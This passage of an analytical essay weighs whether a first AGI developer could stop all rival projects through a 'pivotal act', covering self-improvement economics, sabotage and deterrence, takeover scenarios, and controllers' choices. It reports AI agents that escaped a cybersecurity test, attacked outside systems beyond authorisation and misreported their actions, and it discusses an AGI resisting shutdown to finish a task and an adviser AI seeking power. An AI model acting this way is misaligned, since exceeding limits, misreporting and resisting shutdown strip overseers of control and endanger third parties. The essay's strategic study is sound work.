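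In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a scenario with gaps of similar size. The leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind, and the best Chinese developer is about six months behind. China then steals one of the leader's models. Theft can remove a progress lead almost overnight, but it doesn't give the thief more chips. China in the scenario has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so it can run fewer copies of the stolen model than the company that trained it. Two developers with the same model may therefore still progress at different speeds.

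### How far AI research speeds itself up

The worked example takes the size of the speed-up as given. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. On that evidence, even the twofold speed-ups in the table have not happened yet, and a tenfold speed-up is much further off. But recursive self-improvement could make the speed-up grow.

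Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this feedback has to be. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system of given ability, so halving the computing power needed doubles the efficiency. A gain in efficiency affects further research in two ways. It may make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps with the research. Let *a* be the percentage by which a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of improvement. Let *b* be the percentage by which the same gain raises AI ability, and *c* the percentage by which a 1% gain in ability raises the rate of improvement. Progress then accelerates by itself, without any growth in staff or computing power, if

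a + b × c > 1

With the invented values *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the total is 0.7, so percentage growth slows as efficiency rises, even though AI is helping. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, so that *c* = 2, the total would be 1.2 and percentage growth would speed up. If the total were exactly 1, efficiency would grow at a steady percentage rate.

Above the same threshold, the developer with the better algorithms also has the higher percentage growth, so a follower on the same path falls further behind in relative terms. Kosoy's curve x = 1/(T − t) is an extreme case. If a follower trails the leader along that curve by a constant four months, the leader is only a third more capable a year before time T, but five times as capable one month before T. Below the threshold, a four-month lead gives the leader a shrinking relative advantage.

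Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers report, they calculated that each point has added around 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the productivity, and 15% to about four times. The current feedback is substantial but too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they also found plenty of evidence that it has been growing stronger.

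The exact gap between 9 and 15 deserves little weight, because two of the economists called the calibration very loose and a first draft in a July 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but found none overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One of those reasons is a shortage of computing power. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If thousands of AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, making them cleverer may not help much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used changes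 in relative prices to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but the results were inconclusive. If extra researchers can't make up for it, the developer with the most chips has an advantage that a rival with equally good AI can't easily remove.

AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each using one unit of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the improved step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A developer in the middle of one might think an explosion was starting, and acting on that belief could be a serious mistake.

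They also distinguish skill at improving algorithms from the broader skills that matter in the rest of the economy. A system might become superb at well-defined optimisation problems with easily checked answers without becoming much better at running a factory or planning a military operation. The leader could then have a huge lead on measures of AI research but only a modest advantage over the outside world.

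Finally, money can strengthen the feedback. A company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is already self-evident for individual firms. The effect supports Christiano's argument against hoarding, because a developer that sells nothing gives up this source of growth.

### What an intelligence explosion would do to the lead

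An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by recursive self-improvement. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) classify these explosions by what the AI improves. In a software explosion, it improves only the algorithms. In a chip-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion, it also takes over the production of chips and everything needed to make them. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Davidson et al. estimate that each feedback loop might increase it by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits.

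The important difference for the first developer is how many other people have to take part. A company can rewrite its own software in secret on chips it already has, but expanding the world's chip production requires suppliers, factories and power stations in many places. So Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. An explosion that involves hardware may start more gradually but could still become very fast, so if software progress stalls, AI might still transform the world quickly without giving the first developer much of a lead.

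Whether a software explosion is possible depends partly on the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI did all the research and doubling its efficiency also doubled the research effort, a return above 1 would be enough for progress to keep accelerating. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the data behind them are poor.

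Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and another that it grows tenfold. Suppose, for simplicity, that research effort triples every year. The return is then the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency divided by the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 on the lower estimate and 2.1 on the higher one. Better data would matter because, on the lower estimate, a small error in measuring research effort could move the return below 1.

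The size of an explosion is even harder to predict than its start. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson ran a model many times with randomly chosen assumptions, including how far software could improve before it reached its limits. He based those limits on various people's estimates of how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become, which others then reviewed. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, he agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider and that he should give more probability to very dramatic explosions. A wider range makes a very large progress lead more likely, but it is no evidence about whether the follower would go through the same explosion a few weeks later.

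For a software explosion to help a single developer, improving its own AI must also be the fastest way to make progress. If many companies and universities, all using good AI, make discoveries faster than one AI can by improving itself, a secretive developer falls behind. It can still read what the others publish, but they publish less as they start to keep secrets too.

Yudkowsky has a different reason to think that a short lead could be decisive. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he objected to the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology will have nearly the same effect on the world as one with all of it. Chimpanzees have almost all the machinery of a human brain, he argued, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little innovation relative to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in how well machines played. A developer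 a few months ahead might likewise cross a threshold that its rivals were just short of, and its small technological lead would for a time make it far more powerful than they were.

Christiano responds to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so general usefulness could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers work on usefulness directly, and he expects what they work on to improve smoothly. This is a good reason to expect steady progress on the tasks that customers pay for, but a weaker reason to expect it for abilities that developers don't sell or measure, such as defeating a rival's AI.

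Issawiki suggests why Christiano nevertheless doubts that one developer would end up in control. The runners-up could fight back, and they would soon reach the leader's present level, although the leader would have moved on by then. If the same AI appeared in a world that had nothing like it, even Christiano would presumably expect one side to win quickly.

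## What the first system would have to do, and whether it could

A lead of any size helps the first developer only if the developer can use it to control its rivals. A pivotal act in the narrow sense stops every rival AGI project. To perform one, the developer must find all the projects, disable them, prevent anyone from rebuilding them for years, avoid devastating retaliation, and keep its own AI from going wrong throughout.

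Suppose the chances of success at the first four parts are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier parts succeeded. The chance of succeeding at all four is the product, about 27%. If there is also a 0.9 chance that the AI behaves as intended throughout, the total falls to about 24%. These figures are invented, but they show how a plan can be likely to succeed at each step and still probably fail overall. To have an 80% chance overall, the developer would need about a 96% chance at each of the five parts.

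Some of the parts consist of many smaller tasks. If there are 20 rival projects and the developer has a 98% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all is only about 67%. This assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently, but a well-placed spy could reveal several projects at once, and a mistaken assumption could cause the developer to miss several.

Herd's first reason for doubting that the first AGI will perform a pivotal act is that a slow takeoff would leave it too weak to build microscopic machines that melt its rivals' chips. It would instead have to break into their software to sabotage existing projects, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. Herd thought this could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

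Most research on this kind of sabotage concerns states rather than AGIs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Several critics doubt that the sabotage would work. Their doubts apply to a weak pivotal act too, because a modestly superhuman system would have to use much the same methods.

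### Finding every project

The most visible signs of a large AI project are its chips, data centres and use of computing power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these are unreliable guides to progress, because a rival might pull ahead through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. DeepSeek had spent much less money on it, and needed much less infrastructure, than American companies did for their best models.

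There are also many places to search. The AI Frontiers article counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each of them decentralised to some degree. Security at Western laboratories is poor, so a Chinese developer could probably learn a lot about them. An American developer would find Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate, although leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models.

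Missing a rival's AGI project would let it continue, but mistaking something harmless for an AGI project is dangerous too. If a country were stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, attacking the stockpile would remove no threat and might start a war. Governments could also spread false information to make their AI look less advanced than it is. An AGI could sift far more evidence than human analysts can, but the evidence would still have to be collected first.

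### Disabling the projects

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they point out that frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Well-resourced states can steal information from most laboratories. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Defending against all this would take time and money that a company needs to stay competitive.

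MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's own views, expresses much less confidence that sabotage would stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware rarely reach all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to many organisations, and an operator who noticed an attack could stop it spreading by switching off the power.

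The MIRI essay also describes tabletop exercises its author had seen, in which people play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides then continued more slowly. Even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes never stopped AI development in these games. The sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organisers already believed about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about a real conflict.

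Open military force might not be enough either. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An AGI that could plan attacks better than any general would still have only its side's existing missiles and aircraft.

These writers disagree partly because they expect sabotage to achieve different things. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a state from building superintelligence, since the threat makes reckless methods less attractive and forces a determined state to spend resources on defence. A pivotal act has to work against every rival. A developer that slowed nine rivals by a year but missed the tenth would have made enemies of all ten without securing anything.

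The strongest evidence that an early AGI could do better than past saboteurs is why they failed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, complex secrecy rules have hindered them, and they have had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly by making up for the shortage of experts.

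An early AGI might therefore attempt intrusions on a scale that no state has managed, with thousands of copies working at once. It would still have to predict the results. A developer could break into a thousand networks without knowing whether it had stopped the projects that use them.

Tests on simulated networks can measure how well a system breaks in, but they can't settle whether it could keep a defended state from building AGI. A real state could respond by disconnecting its machines, restoring backups, moving the work elsewhere and striking back, and it could do so for months with the help of its own AI.

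### Preventing rebuilding

The effects of even a perfectly executed attack wear off. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can rebuild its data centres or move training to other facilities. It might also spread the work across many small sites, or put a military project underground. The people who designed the lost systems would still know how to design them.

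This is why Herd's weak act needs elaborate monitoring after the sabotage. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival evades the monitoring, the chance that none does is 59% over five years and 35% over ten. Hacking into software is a poor basis for such monitoring, because each hidden access point works only until somebody discovers it. Lasting supervision would probably require inspectors in other countries' data centres and chip factories, and governments would have to accept them or be forced to.

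The supply of chips is the most promising place for a developer to intervene. Only a few companies can make the best ones, so blocking production might be easier than watching every possible user. But a block wouldn't affect the chips that people already own, and better algorithms would let them do more with those chips every year.

The developer might not need to stop everyone for years on its first attempt. If sabotage delayed all rivals by six months and AGI let the developer work ten times faster than usual, the developer would gain five years' worth of research, which might make a second, stronger attempt possible. The 24% figure would then be too pessimistic, since it is based on a single attempt. But the rivals would also spend those six months preparing, and some could retaliate without AGI.

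### Avoiding retaliation

As Wildeford and Delaney recall, the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney also think that nuclear states could protect their arsenals well enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation, even against a rival with better AI.

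It would be hard for a developer to escape retaliation by hiding its part in the attack. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so the victims might not know whom to blame. But if every leading AI project except one broke down in the same month, they wouldn't need much technical evidence to suspect the survivor. They might also blame the wrong state and start a war that the developer never intended. Secrecy would be even harder once the monitoring began, because nobody could secretly inspect the world's data centres for years.

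An AI company has no territory of its own, so the victim of its attack would probably strike back at the country that hosts it, whether or not that country's government had approved the attack. The government would therefore have a strong reason to take control of the decision whether to attack, or to prevent the attempt.

### Whether rivals would attack first

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would act before the first developer could attack them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument for MAIM with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, so it sabotages the American project or threatens to. The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. If all of this is true, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, and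 no American developer will have the chance to perform a pivotal act with it.

Rivals might feel threatened even by an AGI they believed was safe. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, argues that states and other institutions might fear an aligned AGI almost as much as an unaligned one, because it would give its creator's values an enormous advantage over theirs. A government might attack preemptively to protect its way of life, even if the developer sincerely promised to use its power well. One commenter thought this went too far, because if one company built an AGI that did only what the company wanted, another could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that instead. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary commercial AGI, but not for a pivotal act, which is meant to stop the second company from selling its own AGI.

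MAIM's critics doubt that states would attack in time. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but AI improves in many small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. Whoever is ahead could advance a little at a time without ever giving rivals an obvious reason to act. Governments may not notice the danger, or may not be certain enough of it to risk a war. They currently regard training AI as normal and would consider it outrageous to bomb a data centre.

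In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully automated AI research as the step that would justify sabotage. They don't think states need an exact threshold for every case. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test it. They also argue that, unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on identifying an attacker or surviving a first strike, because the aim is to disable a project before it becomes a weapon.

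Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had earlier raised another objection, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop. Giving up its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could escalate step by step, and that a state that expected this would be unlikely to continue whatever the consequences. Their answer is more convincing if the state believes its rivals are willing to go beyond sabotage, but each further step also makes a general war more likely.

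The first developer has a problem whichever side of the dispute is right. If sabotage is easy, rivals can probably disable its AGI before it acts, and if sabotage is hard, the developer can't disable theirs. A weak pivotal act requires sabotage to work much better for the first developer than for anyone else, and a system only slightly ahead of its rivals is unlikely to give it that advantage.

### How preparation changes the odds

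Rivals that expect a pivotal act can prepare for it. Mazarr proposes a strategy for states, Resilient Equilibrium, which includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, actively defending them and keeping spare capacity. States would also preserve enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, instead of relying on winning the race.

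These proposals are meant to reduce the risk of war between states, but they would also make a pivotal act harder. Suppose they lower the chances of success at the first four parts from 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. With the same 0.9 chance that the AI behaves as intended, the developer's chance of complete success falls from about 24% to about 6%, even though each part still has at least a 40% chance of success.

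Protecting an AI project also has drawbacks. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that other states could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. Spending more on protection also leaves a state with less for research, so it may fall further behind the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Protection could therefore deter a cautious developer from attempting a pivotal act but lead a desperate one to attempt a more violent one.

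A slow takeoff gives rivals time to prepare, but they may not use it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to become useful. He thinks this will keep governments calm, because no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. He also reports that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to expect such a moment. If he is wrong about the pace, that calm would leave them unprepared, and a pivotal act would be easier than the 6% suggests.

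### The same task under a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, rivals might not know that anything had happened. The AI Frontiers article notes that MAIM depends on states having time to detect a rival's progress and respond, and that a breakthrough could be over before they identified it. How much time they would have is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. A critic they answer thought the transition might take only days or weeks.

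A superintelligence might also have better methods than breaking into software. If it could build self-copying machines like those Yudkowsky describes, it could use them to disable chips worldwide and detect new chips. A weapon that disabled nuclear arsenals would remove much of the danger of retaliation. The first four parts of the act would then be far easier than they are for Herd's modestly superhuman system.

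But a rapid gain in intelligence doesn't immediately produce equipment. In an online debate about AGI and war, one participant argued that a state with exponentially growing resources could conquer the planet fairly easily by building enough defensive weapons to stop every nuclear missile and enough robots to occupy all the land. Another replied that nobody could build all this in a day, and that other states would react in the meantime. So whether a fast takeoff solves the problem of retaliation depends largely on whether the AI can find a method that needs little industry. Self-copying machines might be one, but nobody has shown that they would work.

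The fifth part, keeping the AI safe, is harder under a fast takeoff. When AIs quickly design their own successors, people have little chance to check the work, and Hendrycks and Khoja think there is a greater risk that no state will be able to control the result. A modestly superhuman system is easier to supervise, and its makers have had longer to learn how it behaves. For a fast takeoff, the table below uses invented probabilities of 0.95 for each of the first four parts and only 0.5 for the fifth.

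| Part of the act | Slow takeoff, unprepared rivals | Slow takeoff, prepared rivals | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every project | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Disable them | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Prevent rebuilding | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Avoid retaliation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Keep its own AI safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All five | About 24% | About 6% | About 41% |

With these numbers, a pivotal act is most likely to succeed in a fast takeoff, but the AI is least likely to stay under control. Failure would also be worse. If Herd's weak system fails, the result may be a delay or a war, but a superintelligence that goes wrong while taking control of the world's computers may be impossible to stop.

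Rivals can react to the possibility of a fast takeoff before one happens. A state that suspects another is close to a breakthrough can look for better evidence or attack at once, and if it waits too long it may never get another chance. Each side knows the other is thinking this way, which gives both a reason to attack early. The AI Frontiers article warns of this spiral. The first developer could therefore lose its data centres because rivals expected a fast takeoff, even if the takeoff would have been slow.

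### How much time a successful act would buy

The usual reason for wanting a pivotal act is that, if it stops every rival project, researchers can take as long as they need to decide what a more powerful AI should value and to build it safely. One forum writer argued that they might still have very little time, because pressure can come from inside the winning project.

He illustrates this with a developer called Dave, whose AI permanently shuts down all competing projects and prevents anyone from building an AI whose goals differ from the ones they intended. In his example, the United Nations Security Council authorises the launch and a worldwide electorate chooses the goals of the next, much more powerful AI, though his argument doesn't depend on who fills either role. Internal pressure forces the electorate to choose quickly.

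Most of the options would turn out very well. One has an unnoticed flaw in how it combines people's wishes. If the electorate chooses it, people live long and happy lives, but the AI gradually persuades them to let humanity die out over a few dozen generations. The designers have added a simulated judge who can veto the plan as a final safeguard, but the judge is too anxious to object to a world in which nobody is suffering.

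Dave's AI can't help the electorate find the flaw, because he designed it not to discuss which goals to choose. If an AI let researchers work ten times faster, one year without competitors would give them ten years' worth of work. But Dave's researchers get only one year's worth on the choice of goals, which is the question that matters most. He could let the AI take part, but it might then influence the choice in ways nobody intended.

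The example assumes the internal pressure without explaining its source, but several are plausible. The controllers might distrust one another, or doubt that they could control a powerful AI for long. The public might demand cures and wealth that only a more capable system could provide. Some of these pressures would probably grow over time, especially if the monitoring was expensive or people resented it.

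A commenter objected that an act which doesn't buy plenty of time isn't a pivotal act. Another replied with Arbital's example of the fifty copied researchers, who might still fail even though their makers had performed a pivotal act. By Arbital's definition, Dave's act is pivotal, since without it some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. The writer still changed his title from one saying that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time to one about shutting down competing projects. He wanted to leave open whether the shutdown had been good, because a hurried choice of goals could lead to something worse than extinction.

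He concluded that people should start studying the choice of goals now and not count on a pivotal act to give them time later. A developer that attempts one before anybody has done this work might remove all its rivals and still have to gamble on which goals to choose.

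## Whether the people in control would give the order

Dave was willing to use his AI against every competing project, but a real developer might not be. If the first AGI is intent-aligned, whether it attempts a pivotal act depends on the judgement and courage of a few executives or officials.

A value-aligned AGI would not need approval from the people in control, and it might refuse their order if it judged that too many people would die or that no small group should have so much power. One commenter on Herd's work preferred a value-aligned AGI because they thought defending the world against out-of-control AGIs would take drastic, unpleasant and norm-breaking actions, and they doubted that people giving instructions to an AGI would take them.

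### Why Herd expects obedient systems first

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd proposes that an AGI's central goal should be to follow its controllers' instructions as they meant them, and to check before doing anything important. He compares it to a good employee who, when the boss asks for a European division, brings back a plan before committing the company to anything.

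Herd thinks an AGI that follows instructions is an easier target than one with good values, because nobody has to work out and precisely specify what is best for humanity in the far future. People can also correct mistakes by asking the AGI how it would interpret a command and retraining it if they don't like the answer. But this takes time. Herd expects months or years between near-human and superhuman AI, and says the scheme might be too risky in a fast takeoff. His prediction that people will make the decision therefore depends partly on a slow takeoff.

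Herd also expects the people in control to favour obedient AI because they like power. A commenter added that there is a commercial reason for obedience too, since customers pay for an AI that helps them and few would rent one that spent its time on whatever was best for humanity.

In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd considered instruction-following alignment harder than he had first thought, but even more likely to be what developers try. One problem is that an AGI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist being switched off or given a new one, since either would leave the job unfinished. Controllers who ordered an attack on rival projects and lost their nerve halfway might be unable to call it off. Herd suggests a fix that he admits feels like a clumsy hack, which is to give the AGI ranked standing orders to shut down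 when told to, then to stay open to new instructions, and only then to pursue the current task.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and Herd warns that such a model might not follow instructions at a critical moment. An order to break into every rival's computers looks much like the requests that developers want a model to refuse, so the first AGI might refuse to perform a pivotal act even if it obeys its controllers in almost everything else. The controllers could try to train the refusals away, but they would need time and staff willing to do it.

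### Whether to tell it to do the right thing

A critic of Herd's essay argued that the distinction between the two kinds of alignment matters less than it seems, because if an AGI really follows instructions, its controllers can tell it to "do the right thing", and it will. On this view, the world needs a coalition that will give that instruction instead of asking to become god-emperors.

Herd replied that somebody has to specify who the thing should be right for. He also expected the AGI to be only slightly superhuman during the most dangerous period, so it wouldn't know whether a risky takeover was the right move. If there were several AGIs, it would also have to guess the others' plans and abilities. The critic answered that every instruction needs interpretation, even "get me some coffee". Another commenter noted that everyone who isn't omniscient decides with incomplete information.

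Those answers show that the instruction is meaningful, but not that anyone would give it. Controllers who are afraid to order an attack on their rivals would probably be at least as afraid to let an AGI do whatever it thinks is right, since it might attack anyway or turn against them. However, Herd expects that someone may eventually, out of generosity or desperation, release a value-aligned AGI to act on its own.

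### What happened when models had limits to respect

An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on the assumption that the first AGI will do only what its controllers say. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test while trying to complete their assignment and carried out an attack that OpenAI had not authorised. They compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts.

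In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, which Herd's good employee would not do. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Yet it had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its limits (Digital Trends). A pivotal act would need a system that was extremely good at both persisting and staying within its limits.

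The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope, and in some it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often it would carry out unsanctioned attacks in ordinary use.

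In these cases the systems did too much. If an AGI behaved similarly, it might obey an order to disable rival projects but damage hospitals or power stations in the process, then wrongly report that every project had stopped. It might also attack a rival when its controllers had asked only for information about it.

Herd says that even one failure in a thousand is intuitively far too many. If an AGI breaks one instruction in a thousand, and the failures are independent, it has about a 63% chance of breaking at least one of its first thousand instructions. Herd adds that a system with good internal checks might tolerate more errors.

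Developers may fix these problems before they have AGI. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, while keeping the same base model for later versions. Until developers fix these problems, a cautious leader has a practical reason not to order a pivotal act, even if the argument for one is strong.

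### Whether the controllers would have the nerve

Herd's second reason for doubting that the first AGI will perform a pivotal act is that its controllers may not dare to try. "Taking over the world is not for the faint of heart," he writes. One commenter expected AI companies to leave their rivals alone because blocking them would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business.

An executive who ordered the act would be responsible for everything that followed, including any war. If the danger from rivals turned out to be exaggerated, they would have committed an enormous crime for nothing, whereas if they waited and a rival caused a disaster, most people would blame the rival. A slow takeoff makes waiting even easier, because acting may never be obviously better than waiting another week. But a rival may reach the same point within days or weeks.

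Herd thinks governments are more likely to act. They seem fairly willing to take risks, and he considers it naive to expect them not to grab world-changing power while they can. But a government's involvement would make nuclear war more likely. His example is sabotage of a Chinese AGI project, which would be a serious act of war and which China might treat as one.

Takeoff speed affects which of these groups is in charge. Herd expects governments to become involved before any AGI can take over, because he expects progress to be slow enough for them to notice. In a fast takeoff, company executives might have to decide before officials understood what had happened. A slow takeoff could therefore make an attempt more likely by giving the decision to bolder people, though it would probably make the act harder to carry out. This weakens Herd's second reason in the case he was writing about, and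 it fits his change of mind two days after posting.

### Whether an AI adviser would change their minds

The controllers would have a very capable adviser in their AGI. Herd suggests that they might find the courage to give the order once it had carefully explained what would happen if other AGIs spread. They could ask it to analyze each option rather than accept or reject its advice as a whole. The advice might also make them less willing to attack. Another commenter expected a superhuman AI to warn its controllers if treating the situation as winner-take-all would lead to disaster, and to point out any cooperative alternative.

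The commenter who preferred value-aligned systems doubted that people would listen. On questions that nobody can check quickly, such as which politician to elect, people who aren't strongly motivated to hear unwelcome truths may end up with an AI that tells them what they want to hear, and the AI may even believe it. Herd answered that the people controlling the most capable AGI would at least not be the most impulsive or foolish, but said he didn't know whether this would be enough.

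If the controllers ordered a pivotal act, nobody could find out afterwards what would have happened without it. They would also have to consider the interests of the AI advising them. An AI that secretly wanted power would have a strong reason to recommend destroying its competitors, and it might use the same arguments as an honest one.

### The harm done by planning to act

Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a developer can do harm long before anyone gives the order. He imagines an organisation that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. His definition of force covers anything that violates or threatens private property or the norms of public communication, including hacking, physical sabotage, mass propaganda and threats.

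An organisation planning a pivotal act would have to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would stop supporting them. As the team grew, its members would begin to distrust one another too. A new employee who sounded too sympathetic to outsiders might seem likely to betray the plan. If the team did gain a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down, and this haste could increase the risk of extinction.

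Employees move between companies, so rivals would probably hear of the plan. Besides racing harder, they might fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. Frightened people take more risks, so Critch is wary even of jokes about melting the chip factories, which outsiders might take literally.

A critic replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one strategy without comparing it to the alternatives. In the critic's view, the important question was whether aiming for a unilateral act would reduce the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint one. The critic thought a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to happen, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. The critic also argued against relying on governments, since the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous,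 despite frightening demonstrations. Critch answered that the critic was still judging the act as if nothing had led up to it.

An example with invented figures combines both points. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody plans a pivotal act. One developer plans one, has a 20% chance of getting far enough ahead to try it, and would succeed in 24% of attempts, the earlier illustrative figure for a slow takeoff with unprepared rivals. The plan therefore has about a 5% chance of success. Even if success removes all the risk, the plan does more harm than good if fear and racing raise the risk in the other cases above about 31.5%. If the risk starts at 90%, the break-even point is about 94.5%, so the plan can add three times as many percentage points of risk before it becomes harmful. This helps to explain why the idea appeals most to people who expect disaster anyway. The calculation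 leaves out the damage a failed attempt would do.

Another commenter proposed as a compromise that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to gain the means should use them. They argued that bad people will act whatever the norm is, and that good people don't need to race each other if any of them would use the opportunity well. They added that a developer in this position would have learned that takeoff was fast and that regulation had failed. Someone else disputed that takeoff must have been fast, since an AI might disable its rivals by spending a month finding a few software flaws.

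The compromise avoids some of the harm if the opportunity comes as a surprise. But as another reply observed, a sensible team would see the opportunity coming long before it had the system. The team would then have to decide what it intended to do, and rivals who knew it accepted the norm would have much the same reason to fear it.

### What developers have stated

Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse the idea of a pivotal act, and that every successful AI research group he had talked to was unconvinced by the argument for it. This is some evidence of what their leaders thought at the time, but it can't rule out a secret plan, because the harms Critch describes would give any developer planning a pivotal act good reason to hide it.

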